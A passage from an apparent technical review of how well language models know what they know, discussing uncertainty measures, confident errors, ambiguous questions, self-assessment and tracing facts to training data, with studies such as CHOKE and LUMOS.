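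### Working without reference answers

The main advantage of uncertainty quantification over answer checking is that it can be used on questions that have no recorded answer. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-known people. They split the text into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three times. If the new answers disagreed with one another or with the original claim, semantic entropy was high and the claim was suspect. The researchers labelled the claims true or false by hand only to evaluate the method. It was better at picking out false claims than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

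Developers can use the same signal to decide when a system should search the web. Chen and colleagues had a small model answer trivia questions from its weights when Internal Confidence was above a threshold and use web search results when it was below. With a suitable threshold, the system searched less without losing accuracy. Developers can also sort large sets of training questions this way, as R-Tuning-U, a variant of R-Tuning, does with entropy.

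These methods still rely on reference answers to some extent. P(IK) and probes need them for training, and P(True) works best with labelled examples. Entropy can be calculated without them, but somebody has to decide whether a value such as 0.80 is low enough to trust. Choosing a sensible threshold requires a set of questions with known answers, similar to the ones the system will face, to find out how often the model is right at each level of entropy.

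## Where certainty and knowledge come apart

A threshold chosen this way is right only on average. A model may confidently give a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. It may also seem uncertain about a fact it holds when the question has several right answers.

### Confident errors on known facts

Some confident errors occur because the model learned a falsehood, as with the models that Tian and Rizoiu trained to name Berlin as France's capital. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that the model could also answer correctly. They call these errors CHOKE, for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence".

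To find questions the model could answer, they first asked it each trivia question once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. Each prompt started with three example questions and their answers. They kept the questions that the model consistently got right.

They then asked the same questions after a different opening. In the "child" version, the user is working on a big school project, finds some of the material hard and asks for help. In the "Alice-Bob" version, two students take a difficult test that they only need to pass. Alice, the cleverer one, asks the questions, and Bob tries his best to answer. This prompt contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Neither version changes the questions or suggests a wrong answer, yet the models now got some wrong. To avoid counting correct paraphrases as errors, the researchers removed replies that closely resembled the reference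 answer or contained a synonym of it. These and similar filters removed 10 to 45 percent of the apparent errors.

Finally, they measured how certain the model was of each wrong answer, using the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens, or semantic entropy. They set the threshold for "certain" at the value that gave the fewest mistakes, where a mistake is a wrong answer above the threshold or a right answer below it. Suppose four right answers have certainties of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and four wrong ones have 0.85, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 gives only one mistake, the wrong answer at 0.85, and no other threshold gives fewer. One of the four wrong answers therefore counts as certain.

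The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong answers to set the threshold. In the full data, right answers are much more common, so the best threshold would be lower and even more errors would count as certain.

Between 10 and 40 percent of the errors exceeded the threshold, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. For the pre-trained Mistral 7B with the child prompt, about 20 percent of errors had a first-token probability above 0.5. For the version trained to follow instructions, about 20 percent had a probability of 0.9 or higher. Llama and Gemma models showed a similar difference, which fits the evidence that further training often makes models overconfident. The larger Gemma 2 27B was as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more certain.

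Simhi and colleagues also tested whether the confident errors were noise. They compared the sets of confident errors from the two prompts by dividing the number of questions in both sets by the number in either (the Jaccard similarity). For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of trivia questions, with certainty measured by token probability, the similarity was 27 percent. Random sets of the same size, drawn from all the errors, had an average similarity of under 4 percent. The similarity was higher than chance for every model and measure, although in the weakest case it was only 7 percent, against 3 percent for random sets.

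The same questions tend to produce confident errors under both prompts, which rules out pure chance but not grading mistakes. If the new opening leads a model to give a correct answer that the filters do not recognise, that answer will probably be confident and recur under the other prompt. The filters make such mistakes less likely, but someone would have to read the remaining errors to know how many are real.

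### What induced errors can't show

The 10 to 40 percent figure doesn't measure how often confident errors occur in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that would draw out errors. It is also a share of the errors, not of all answers. If a changed prompt made a model miss 2,000 of 20,000 questions it could answer, and 20 percent of those errors were confident, the model would make confident errors on 2 percent of the questions.

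Another problem with the Alice-Bob prompt is that it asks the model to write the reply of Bob, the weaker of two students, so a high probability for a wrong answer might be a confident prediction of what Bob would say. This can't be the whole explanation, because the child prompt has no such character and gave similar results.

Whether a wrong answer counts as certain also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer with a probability of 0.51 counts, though few people would call it certain. The errors at 0.9 and above show more convincingly that a model can recall a fact in one setting and assign a high probability to a wrong answer in another, so high certainty does not guarantee that the model is using a fact it holds. These errors differ from Kim and colleagues' confabulations, for which no rewording produced the right answer.

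### Wrong answers without a hedge

Most users never see a probability and can judge a model's certainty only from the wording of its answer. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, and recorded whether the answers contained hedges such as "I think" or "might". They did not ask the models to state their confidence.

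The models gave 75.3 percent of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 60.8 percent for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5 percent for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedges were somewhat informative, since they appeared in 24.7 percent of wrong answers and 11.1 percent of right ones. But the wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

Only 2.1 percent of the wrong answers used emphatic words like "definitely". The remaining unhedged errors, 73.2 percent of the wrong answers, fell into a middle category for plain statements. That category also included answers with "likely" or "generally", which many readers would consider hedges. The models were also told to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged them from expressing doubt.

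The service that ran the models did not return token probabilities, and Sadi and colleagues did not test whether the models held the facts. An unhedged error in this study could therefore be a CHOKE error, a learned falsehood, or a low-probability guess.

### Questions with several right answers

The opposite failure is easier to produce. A model that knows many right answers may seem uncertain because it gives a different one each time, as it may when asked to name a city in Australia.

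Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, describe the problem mathematically. Let *p\** be the true distribution over answers and *p* the model's distribution. The total uncertainty, which they measure by cross-entropy, has two parts:

CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

The first part, H(p\*), is the entropy of the true answers. It is zero if the question has only one. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the true one:

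KL(p\* ‖ p) = Σ p\*ᵢ ln(p\*ᵢ / pᵢ)

Tomov and colleagues treat this second part as the model's lack of knowledge. If only one answer is right, this part equals −ln *p*(right answer), which is large when the model gives that answer a low probability.

For questions with one right answer, high entropy always means this gap is large, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't put much of it on the right answer. Low entropy doesn't ensure a small gap, because a model can be certain of a wrong answer. Tomov and colleagues can guarantee only that such cases are rare if the model performs well on average.

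Both guarantees fail when several answers are right. Suppose a model is asked to name a princess in the film *Frozen* and gives Elsa a probability of 0.67 and Anna 0.33, for an entropy of 0.63. Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distribution from how often Wikipedia mentions each answer and got the same two numbers, so the gap between the two distributions is zero. If a question had only one right answer and a model split its probability in the same way, the entropy would still be 0.63, but the gap would be 0.40 if the favoured answer were right and 1.11 if it were wrong.

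This holds for any distribution. The truth might match it exactly, so that the gap is zero, or the only right answer might be the one to which the model gives the lowest probability. With *K* possible answers, that probability is at most 1/*K*, so the gap is at least ln *K*. Any formula that uses only the model's distribution gives the same result in both cases.

In tests on six models, semantic entropy predicted the size of the gap well for trivia questions with one answer, scoring 0.73 to 0.91 on a scale like AUROC's. It did worse on two collections of questions with several answers, scoring 0.52 to 0.59 on one and 0.57 to 0.67 on the other. Linear probes on the hidden states also did worse on questions with several answers, scoring 0.56 to 0.65, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 on the trivia questions.

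The near-random scores depend partly on how the study defines knowledge. A model that answered "Elsa" 99 percent of the time and "Anna" 1 percent would have a gap of 0.89 because those rates do not match how often the two names appear in Wikipedia. Both answers are right, so the gap is irrelevant to whether the model holds the fact.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) avoids this problem by accepting any right answer. It compared 16 uncertainty measures on five models, using 539 questions written in matched versions. One version had a single right answer, and another asked for any one of several, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. A measure scored 0 if discarding the answers it rated most uncertain worked no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 if it worked as well as possible. Semantic entropy fell from 0.59 on single-answer questions to 0.43 on questions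 with several answers. Stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26, although it does not depend on how widely the answers are spread. Both measures still worked better than discarding answers at random.

A model can also appear uncertain about a fact it holds when its answers differ in detail, as with the two launch dates for BSkyB. One trivia question in Tomov and colleagues' single-answer collection asks where in England Judi Dench was born, with "Yorkshire" as the reference answer. "York" is also right, so a model that alternated between the two would appear uncertain despite knowing where she was born.

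Researchers who write their own questions can avoid most of this by asking for one thing at a stated level of detail ("In which county...?"), but chatbot developers can't control what users ask.

### Vague questions

A question can also be too vague to have a definite answer. *Why Don't You Know?* found that removing the details that made a question answerable lowered measured uncertainty rather than raising it. The models often settled on one interpretation and answered confidently.

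Sadi and colleagues saw the same behaviour in how models worded their answers. They removed necessary information from questions, for example changing one about which tribe Geronimo led to "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, 52.0 percent of their answers were wrong, compared with 39.1 percent for the full questions. But they hedged these wrong answers only slightly more often (27.3 percent against 22.3), a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7 percent of the answers mentioned the missing information or said what the model had assumed.

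Clarifying a question is one way to find out whether it is the source of a model's uncertainty. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) generates several clarified versions of a question and compares the model's answers. If the answers differ between versions, the original question was ambiguous. If the model is still unsure after clarification, it probably lacks information.

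For example, a question about how many levels Pac-Man has could mean the total (256) or the number before the difficulty stops rising (21). Suppose a model gives each answer half the time, so the entropy of its answers is 0.69 nats. If it always answers 256 when asked for the total and 21 when asked about difficulty, the entropy for each clarified question is zero, and all the original uncertainty came from the ambiguity. If it still gives each answer half the time to both clarified questions, none of the uncertainty came from the ambiguity.

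*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) had a second model read a set of conflicting answers and judge whether they conflicted because the question was unclear or because the first model lacked knowledge. Clarifying the question greatly reduced uncertainty in the cases judged unclear, but had little effect in those attributed to missing knowledge. This suggests that the pattern of disagreement contains information that a single entropy score leaves out.

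The Pac-Man example comes from *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which trained a classifier to estimate how ambiguous a question is. Combining this estimate with an uncertainty score predicted errors better than the score alone. Adding the estimate helped even with models already trained to represent several plausible answers.

### The knowable and the unknowable

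These methods work on questions, but the same problem arises in ordinary text. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a model that holds this fact should be nearly certain of the next word. After "Vänern is", many words are possible, and more knowledge would not determine which comes next. A model that lacks the fact could have the same entropy in both cases. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried to separate uncertainty due to missing knowledge from uncertainty due to text that could continue in many ways.

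The true distribution of the next word is unknown, so the researchers used a larger model's predictions in its place. They found tokens about which a small model, such as LLaMA 7B, was uncertain, and gave the same text to a large one, such as LLaMA 65B. If the large model was almost certain, they labelled the token knowable, because the small model apparently lacked information that the large one had. If the large model was also uncertain, they labelled the token unknowable. The text came from Wikipedia articles written after the models were trained, so the large model could not have memorised them.

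They then trained probes to predict the label from the small model's hidden states, without access to the large model. To stop the probes from merely reading off the small model's entropy, they trained separate probes for narrow entropy ranges, such as 2 to 3. They also balanced the two classes by the preceding token. The probes had an AUROC above 0.9 on Wikipedia text, and above 0.8 when the researchers applied them to other material, such as computer code.

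A second method, which needed no labels, added one of the small model's likely next words to the text and then showed the model the original text again. If the model lacks a fact, it should tend to copy the added word as if it were new information, whereas if it has learned that many words could follow, it should keep spreading its probability among them. The entropy on the second showing predicted the labels better than chance, but less well than the probes.

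These results don't contradict Tomov and colleagues' proof, because both methods use more than the model's original distribution. It is less clear what the probes detect. The knowable tokens were often dates, names and technical terms, so a probe could do well by recognising that a name or date comes next. This would help little on a set of factual questions, where nearly every answer is a name or date, which might explain why Tomov and colleagues' probes did so much worse.

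The labels also depend on the larger model. If it lacks a fact too, the fact counts as unknowable, and if it is confident of a falsehood, the falsehood counts as knowable. Using a better large model would change some labels even if the small model stayed the same. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the labels noisy. Their main test left out cases in which the large model was only somewhat more certain than the small one, so performance on ordinary text would probably be lower.

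### Recall and truth

An accurate probe may be detecting something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject.

They illustrate this with two kinds of error. A model that has learned nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston might say she was born in Portland, just because it is a plausible city. The same model might say Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because the two names often appear together in its training data. He was born in Honolulu, but the Chicago answer still draws on a learned association, as a correct answer would.

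Cheang and colleagues sorted errors into these kinds by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name, which stops information about the subject from reaching the point where the model produces its answer. They measured how much this changed the output distribution. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they classed the error as association-driven. LLaMA-3-8B answered 12,293 questions and made 1,406 association-driven errors and 7,381 other errors.

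They then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from right answers:

| Signal | LLaMA, association-driven errors | LLaMA, other errors | Mistral, association-driven errors | Mistral, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
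| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The numbers are AUROCs. All four signals detected most errors that were not driven by an association. For errors that were, the answer's probability was no better than chance at detecting them, and the probes were only moderately better than chance.

The sorting method partly explains this. Blocking the subject tends to change a distribution more when the model had concentrated its probability on one answer, so the method selects confident errors, which a probability score is bound to miss. The probes are better evidence because the researchers trained them specifically to separate these errors from right answers, with 1,000 examples of each.

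Still, an AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, so the hidden states seem to contain some information about truth. Gekhman and colleagues' probe, which compared answers to the same question, could often rank a right answer above wrong ones that the model strongly preferred. Hidden states may therefore be more useful for picking the right answer from several than for judging whether a single answer can be trusted.

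Association-driven errors are most common for well-known subjects. They made up 14 percent of all answers about the most-viewed subjects, but only 1 percent about the least-viewed. Other errors rose from 34 percent of answers about the most-viewed subjects to 94 percent about the least-viewed. Low certainty is therefore a good sign that a model has learned little about an obscure person, but a poor way to detect that it has confused two facts about a famous person.

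### Does a model have special access to its own knowledge?

Like P(IK), other scores may predict errors largely by measuring how hard a question is for any model. The usual test is whether another model can predict the errors equally well. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model has privileged access to its own state only if it can report on that state better than another model given the same outside information.

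In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU exam questions. When the predictors were given both the question and the answer, Qwen predicted both models' success more accurately, probably because it had learned more of the right answers. When they were given only the question, neither model had an advantage in predicting its own success. Llama's predictions were right 77.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.2 percent for Qwen on the same task.

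Those two percentages are weak evidence on their own. Llama answers about 78 percent of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always output "correct" would do equally well. A more informative comparison in the study used two copies of the smaller Qwen3-8B, one trained on records of its own right and wrong answers and the other on the records of eight models. The second copy was better at predicting Qwen3-8B's success, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. It was trained on more examples in total, but most of them came from other models, so much of what it learned must apply to language models in general.

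Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found similar results with older models. After training for the task, Mistral 7B judged LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B itself did. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found a small advantage for self-prediction.

Such predictors learn more than which questions are difficult. Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels, so the predictor could learn only which questions the model tends to get wrong. It still did about as well as a simple probe, but clearly worse than a predictor trained on the real answers. The better predictor must therefore have learned something about whether an answer fits its question, which another model can learn too.

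### Where models disagree

The strongest evidence for privileged access comes from questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using hidden states recorded after the question. Some probes used the model's own states, and others used those of a different model given the same question. On full sets of questions, the model's own states gave little or no consistent advantage.

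But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions, so a sign that one would succeed was usually a sign that the other would too. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the model's own states now gave better predictions, even when the comparison included a larger model. The advantage was small, at 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on two collections of trivia questions. There was no advantage on mathematics problems.

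The advantage was close to zero in the early layers, appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the model, and grew in later layers. This pattern would be expected if the signal came from recalling facts about the subject. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend less on recalled facts than on the problem itself, which any model can read.

Another model's hidden states may indicate whether that model will succeed, and a probe trained on them to predict the target model's success will rely on this. On questions where the two models differ, the indication is always wrong about the target, which puts the probe at a disadvantage. A probe on the target's own states could then do better even if those states contained no information about the target's success. But each of the main models served as both target and rival, and each had an advantage when it was the target, so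 at least some of them must contain information about their own recall that the others lack.

Other recent results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how a change to the prompt would alter their own answers or the other model's, and found no advantage for self-prediction. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) recorded a model's hidden states as it wrote, before it stated its answer. A probe on these states predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.641 for a simple classifier that read the same text, but it did not beat a fine-tuned language model reading the text. Some signal remained when the study compared two answers to the same question, and the question's difficulty cannot explain that signal.

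For testing what a particular model holds, the size of the effect matters more than whether it exists. Retesting a score on questions that similar models answer differently, as Ashuach and colleagues did, shows how much of the score's performance depends on the model itself.

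## Comparing both tests with records of the training data

Answer checking and uncertainty quantification both examine a trained model. Its training data provides a third kind of evidence, because a single reply doesn't show whether the fact was in that data, even if the model assigns the reply a high probability. If thousands of training documents state that Dante was born in Florence, a model that gets his birthplace wrong has probably failed to recall it. If no document states it, a right answer must come from a guess or an inference.

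Most developers do not publish their training data, and a published collection may run to trillions of words. Early studies therefore relied on approximations.

### Entity linking and page views

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of a question. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used entity linking, in which a program matches each name in a text to an entry in a database, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as one person. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

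Accuracy rose steeply with the number of matching documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of trivia questions with around ten matching documents, and more than 55 percent of those with 10,000. Questions with few matching documents do not seem to have been harder in themselves, since people given the relevant text did best on them. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents that matched a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents, which suggests that training on more matching documents raises accuracy. It also had about 30 percent less training text, which may explain a small part of the fall.

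The researchers discarded any question with no matching document because they thought the linking program had probably made a mistake. Their results therefore do not show how often a model correctly answers questions that have no matching document in its training data.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page as a stand-in for its frequency in the training data. Page views are public, so this works even for a model like GPT-3, whose training data is secret. Across some 14,000 questions, models were right more often about popular subjects, but the correlation was only about 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model and 0.1 for a small open one. Models did well on questions about countries whether or not the subject was popular, probably because the subjects' names gave the answer away.

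In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled mentions of people, places and organisations in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. They then trained models of up to a billion parameters on the text. The number of passages that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer predicted the models' accuracy better than page views did.

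### Searching open training data

Newer tools search the training text itself. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a program that can count how often a phrase occurs in a trillion-token collection in under 20 milliseconds on average. The program uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the collection, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "Dante was born in Florence" are next to one another in this list, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a more compact index and offers a public website for searching two training collections and three recent web crawls. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that starts from a model's output and finds training documents that share long stretches of text with it.

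Exact search suits quotations better than facts. A search for "Dante was born in Florence" misses "the poet, a native of Florence". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code and found a similar weakness. Renaming the variables broke up the matching stretches, and the tool often failed to rank the true source first for passages longer than about 15 tokens.

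Adding alternative names to a search creates the opposite problem, because "Buffalo" may be a football team, a city or an animal. When Gottesman and colleagues searched for exact names, 84 percent of the passages they retrieved were about the right subject. The figure fell to 27 percent when they included alternative names and ignored capital letters. For their own labels, it was at least 97 percent. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) offers a compromise, a method that can search trillions of tokens while allowing for replaced, added or missing words. It should find more paraphrases, but a sentence like "he was born there" would still be hard to find.

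These tools also need public training data, which most models lack even when anyone can download their weights. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that indexing the six trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3, an open model, took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time and produced a 52-terabyte index.

### LUMOS

Ye and colleagues designed LUMOS to compare both tests with training records. They used the 7, 13 and 32 billion parameter versions of OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data.

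For the "seen" questions, they had another model, Qwen 2.5 32B, write multiple-choice questions about passages from the web pages, Wikipedia articles and academic papers in the training data. They also searched the training data for each subject's exact name, and compared the most frequently named subjects with those named only once.

The "unseen" questions concern events after 25 March 2025, when the OLMo 2 models were already complete. Some come from RealTimeQA, a set of news questions, and others from Wikipedia articles on current events. This control doesn't require a search of the training data, which can't include reports of events that hadn't happened yet.

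A question about a recent event may still have an answer that was known earlier, such as the name of a long-serving minister. Ye and colleagues therefore removed the answer options and asked each of the three models every event question 11 times. They kept a question for their main analysis only if all 33 replies were wrong.

In the main test, each question had four options, and each model again answered 11 times, once with greedy decoding and ten times with sampling. Accuracy is the share of all replies that were correct, and agreement the share that went to the model's most common option. The table gives both as percentages:

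| Questions | 7B accuracy | 7B agreement | 13B accuracy | 13B agreement | 32B accuracy | 32B agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, academic | 75.5 | 86.8 | 79.8 | 91.1 | 83.0 | 94.7 |
| Seen, web | 70.1 | 83.4 | 74.3 | 85.2 | 80.2 | 89.7 |
| Seen, frequent subjects | 86.5 | 92.7 | 87.7 | 94.4 | 92.2 | 97.0 |
| Seen, subjects named once | 53.6 | 74.0 | 60.9 | 76.0 | 68.2 | 82.5 |
| Unseen, RealTimeQA | 33.9 | 74.5 | 38.2 | 71.9 | 43.6 | 78.7 |
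| Unseen, current events | 32.9 | 73.0 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 43.8 | 79.8 |

Every model did far better on questions it had seen in training than on unseen ones, and better on frequent subjects than on rare ones. Giving the models five solved examples, or letting them reason first, barely changed the results on unseen questions. Having seen a question made much less difference in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer. The 32B model solved 90 percent of school problems from its training data and 88 percent of new ones of the same kind.

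### Right answers about unseen events

The 32B model chose the correct option about 44 percent of the time on events it could not have learned about. With four options, the usual correction for guessing gives

k = (4 × 0.44 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.25

The model should hold almost none of these facts, but a researcher who knew nothing about the training data would conclude that it held a quarter of them. The difference must come from educated guesses, which the correction does not remove.

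Larger models seem to be better at answering these questions when given options. The corrected figure is about 11 percent for the 7B model and 16 percent for the 13B model. All the models had failed these questions in all 33 open-form attempts, so the options must have helped.

Other studies found the same effect. For *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024), a language model wrote questions from each day's news, each with one right option and three wrong ones. GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, chose correctly 43 percent of the time on events of 2024. Some of these events were partly predictable. For example, one question was which of Disney+, Hulu, Amazon Prime Video and Netflix would stream the film *The First Omen*. The answer was Hulu. A model that had learned that Disney owns the studio behind the earlier *Omen* films could narrow the choice to Disney+ and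 Hulu, and would then be right half the time by guessing.

Another reason, Dai and colleagues suggest, may be that the machine-written wrong options were less plausible than the truth. To test how much the options alone reveal, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It succeeded 39 percent of the time on the four-option exam questions of MMLU and 61 percent on a machine-written imitation of them. Because this model was trained to find such cues, its scores measure how much information the options contain, not how much of it a model normally uses. Asking the question without options removes these cues.

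### Agreement about unseen events

Agreement was also high on the unseen questions, at about 79 percent for the 32B model. If a model picked at random, its most common option would make up about 41 percent of 11 replies on average. The 32B model usually settled on one answer, even though it could not have learned which was right.

The model chose its favoured options in 79 percent of replies, but only 44 percent of replies were correct. Therefore, in at least 35 percent of replies, the model chose a favoured option that was wrong.

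Agreement was also a poor indicator of exposure in training. For the 7B model, it averaged 74.0 percent on subjects named once in the training data, and 74.5 and 73.0 percent on the two sets of unseen events. Accuracy differed more, at 54 percent for subjects named once and 33 to 34 percent for the events. Frequent subjects differed clearly from the other groups on both measures.

The multiple-choice format probably raises agreement, because a model has only four possible answers. A model that always chose the letter A would have perfect agreement. Answers to open questions would probably vary more, so these percentages should not be applied to semantic entropy. But they show that agreement among a fixed set of options can be high even when the model was never exposed to the fact.

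Reasoning made the 32B model slightly more consistent but not much more accurate. On RealTimeQA, agreement rose from 79 to 83 percent and accuracy from 44 to 46 percent. Ye and colleagues also report that reasoning inflated a probability score for the 7B model from 28 to 53 percent on the same questions. This is weaker evidence of misplaced confidence because the score is the average token probability of the *correct* answer. With reasoning, the score also seems to include the reasoning text, much of which is easy to predict.

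### What the filter changes

Keeping only the questions that the models had always failed makes it less likely that any model had learned the answers. It also removes questions about events that a well-informed model could predict, so the remaining questions are harder than typical questions about the future. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias and also report results without the filter.

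Filtering had a large effect on the current-events questions. The 32B model scored 60.5 percent on the unfiltered questions and 43.8 percent on the filtered ones. On RealTimeQA, the score was slightly lower without the filter, at 41.8 percent compared with 43.6 percent, and the 7B model's score was 9 points lower. This is odd, because removing questions that at least one model could answer should make a set harder. The two versions of RealTimeQA may differ in some way besides the filter.

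The choice of version matters when the unseen score serves as an estimate of guessing. With *p* for accuracy and a measured guessing rate *g* in place of 1/*m*, the correction for blind guessing becomes

k = (p − g) / (1 − g)

The 32B model scored 68.2 percent on subjects named once. The share of those facts it appears to hold depends heavily on *g*:

| Source of the guessing rate | g | Facts apparently held |
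|---|---|---|
| Blind choice among four options | 25.0% | 58% |
| Current events, filtered | 43.8% | 43% |
| Current events, unfiltered | 60.5% | 20% |

None of these estimates is reliable. The filtered rate is probably too low because the filter removed predictable answers, and the unfiltered rate may be too high because the model had learned some of the answers before the events. The seen and unseen questions also come from different sources and may not be equally easy to guess. A fairer comparison would use the same program to write both kinds of question from similar passages.

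The unfiltered results also weaken a claim about rare facts. According to Ye and colleagues, the 7B model encodes these facts internally but often fails to express them. They cite its 54 percent accuracy and the average score of 84 percent that a probe gave to correct answers about subjects named once. The average was almost as high on unfiltered current events, at 81 percent, so a high score does not show that the model learned the fact from its training data. The tests with original passages give better evidence that models hold rare facts without recalling them.

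### Self-assessment on seen and unseen questions

In the LUMOS answer-checking test, a model is shown its own answer and asked whether it is correct. The paper's abstract states that models judge their answers reliably on trained content (83 percent) but fall to chance on unseen content (49 percent). Both figures match the 32B model's results with reasoning. Without reasoning, the 32B model scored 55 and 53 percent on the two unseen sets.

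The 7B model showed the reverse pattern. It correctly judged only 28 and 34 percent of its answers on the two seen sets, compared with 61 and 66 percent on the unseen ones. It would be strange for a model to assess itself better on events it had never read about.

The likely explanation is that each model tends to give the same verdict whatever the answer. If a model always says "incorrect", it will be right whenever its answer is wrong, so its score will be 100 percent minus its accuracy. If it always says "correct", its score will equal its accuracy. Those two rules come close to most of the results:

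| | Seen, academic | Seen, web | RealTimeQA | Current events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model | 28.0% | 34.3% | 61.3% | 66.3% |
| 7B, if it always said "incorrect" | 24.5% | 29.9% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| 32B model | 83.8% | 79.7% | 54.8% | 53.5% |
| 32B, if it always said "correct" | 83.0% | 80.2% | 43.6% | 43.8% |

The 7B model accepted only about 14 percent of its correct answers on seen questions, which suggests that it rejected almost everything, although Ye and colleagues attribute its results to overconfidence. The 13B model scored 63 and 56 percent on seen questions, lower than if it had always answered "correct".

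The 32B model did score lower on unseen questions than on seen ones, but a model that accepts most of its answers will score lower whenever fewer of them are right, even if its judgement is no worse. On unseen questions, the 32B model scored about 10 points higher than it would have by always saying "correct", but slightly lower than by always saying "incorrect". The paper acknowledges that it did not account for the balance of right and wrong answers. AUROC, which does not depend on that balance, would be a better measure of whether exposure improves self-assessment.

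### Finding the real cutoff

Questions about later events work as a control only if the training data predates those events. Developers usually report a cutoff date, but *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that the effective cutoff often differs greatly from the reported one and can vary between sources within the same training data. For example, a model may have learned from an old copy of Wikipedia and much newer news articles.

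Researchers can estimate a model's training cutoff by asking about events from successive months and looking for a sudden fall in performance. When *LLMLagBench* (2025) did this with Grok-4, the quality of the model's answers stayed high for events from early 2021 to late 2024, then fell sharply as refusals rose. Refusals complicate the method, because developers can train a model to decline questions about events after a stated date even if its training data covers them. It is safer to use events that happened after the weights were released, as LUMOS did.

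### Why exposure is not proof

A document can contain both a subject and an answer without stating the fact that connects them. A page about a tour of Italy, for example, might mention both Dante and Florence without saying where he was born. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 trivia questions. Only 33 percent of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, while 27 percent had some relevant information and 40 percent had none. Someone relying on a single match would therefore often conclude that the training data stated a fact when it didn't.

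Even text that states the fact may have little effect on the model. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) matched documents in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair. They then repeated the last stage of pre-training for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with the thousands of chosen documents substituted into the training data. They compared the new model with the official one, whose training data was otherwise the same.

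The main analysis covered 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair included once in training. Including a document raised the log-probability of its tokens by 0.022 on average relative to its partner, making each token about 2 percent more probable. The included document gained more than its partner in 85 percent of pairs, so the effect was real, but it was too small to identify most individual documents. A threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the excluded documents correctly flagged only 3.8 percent of the included ones.

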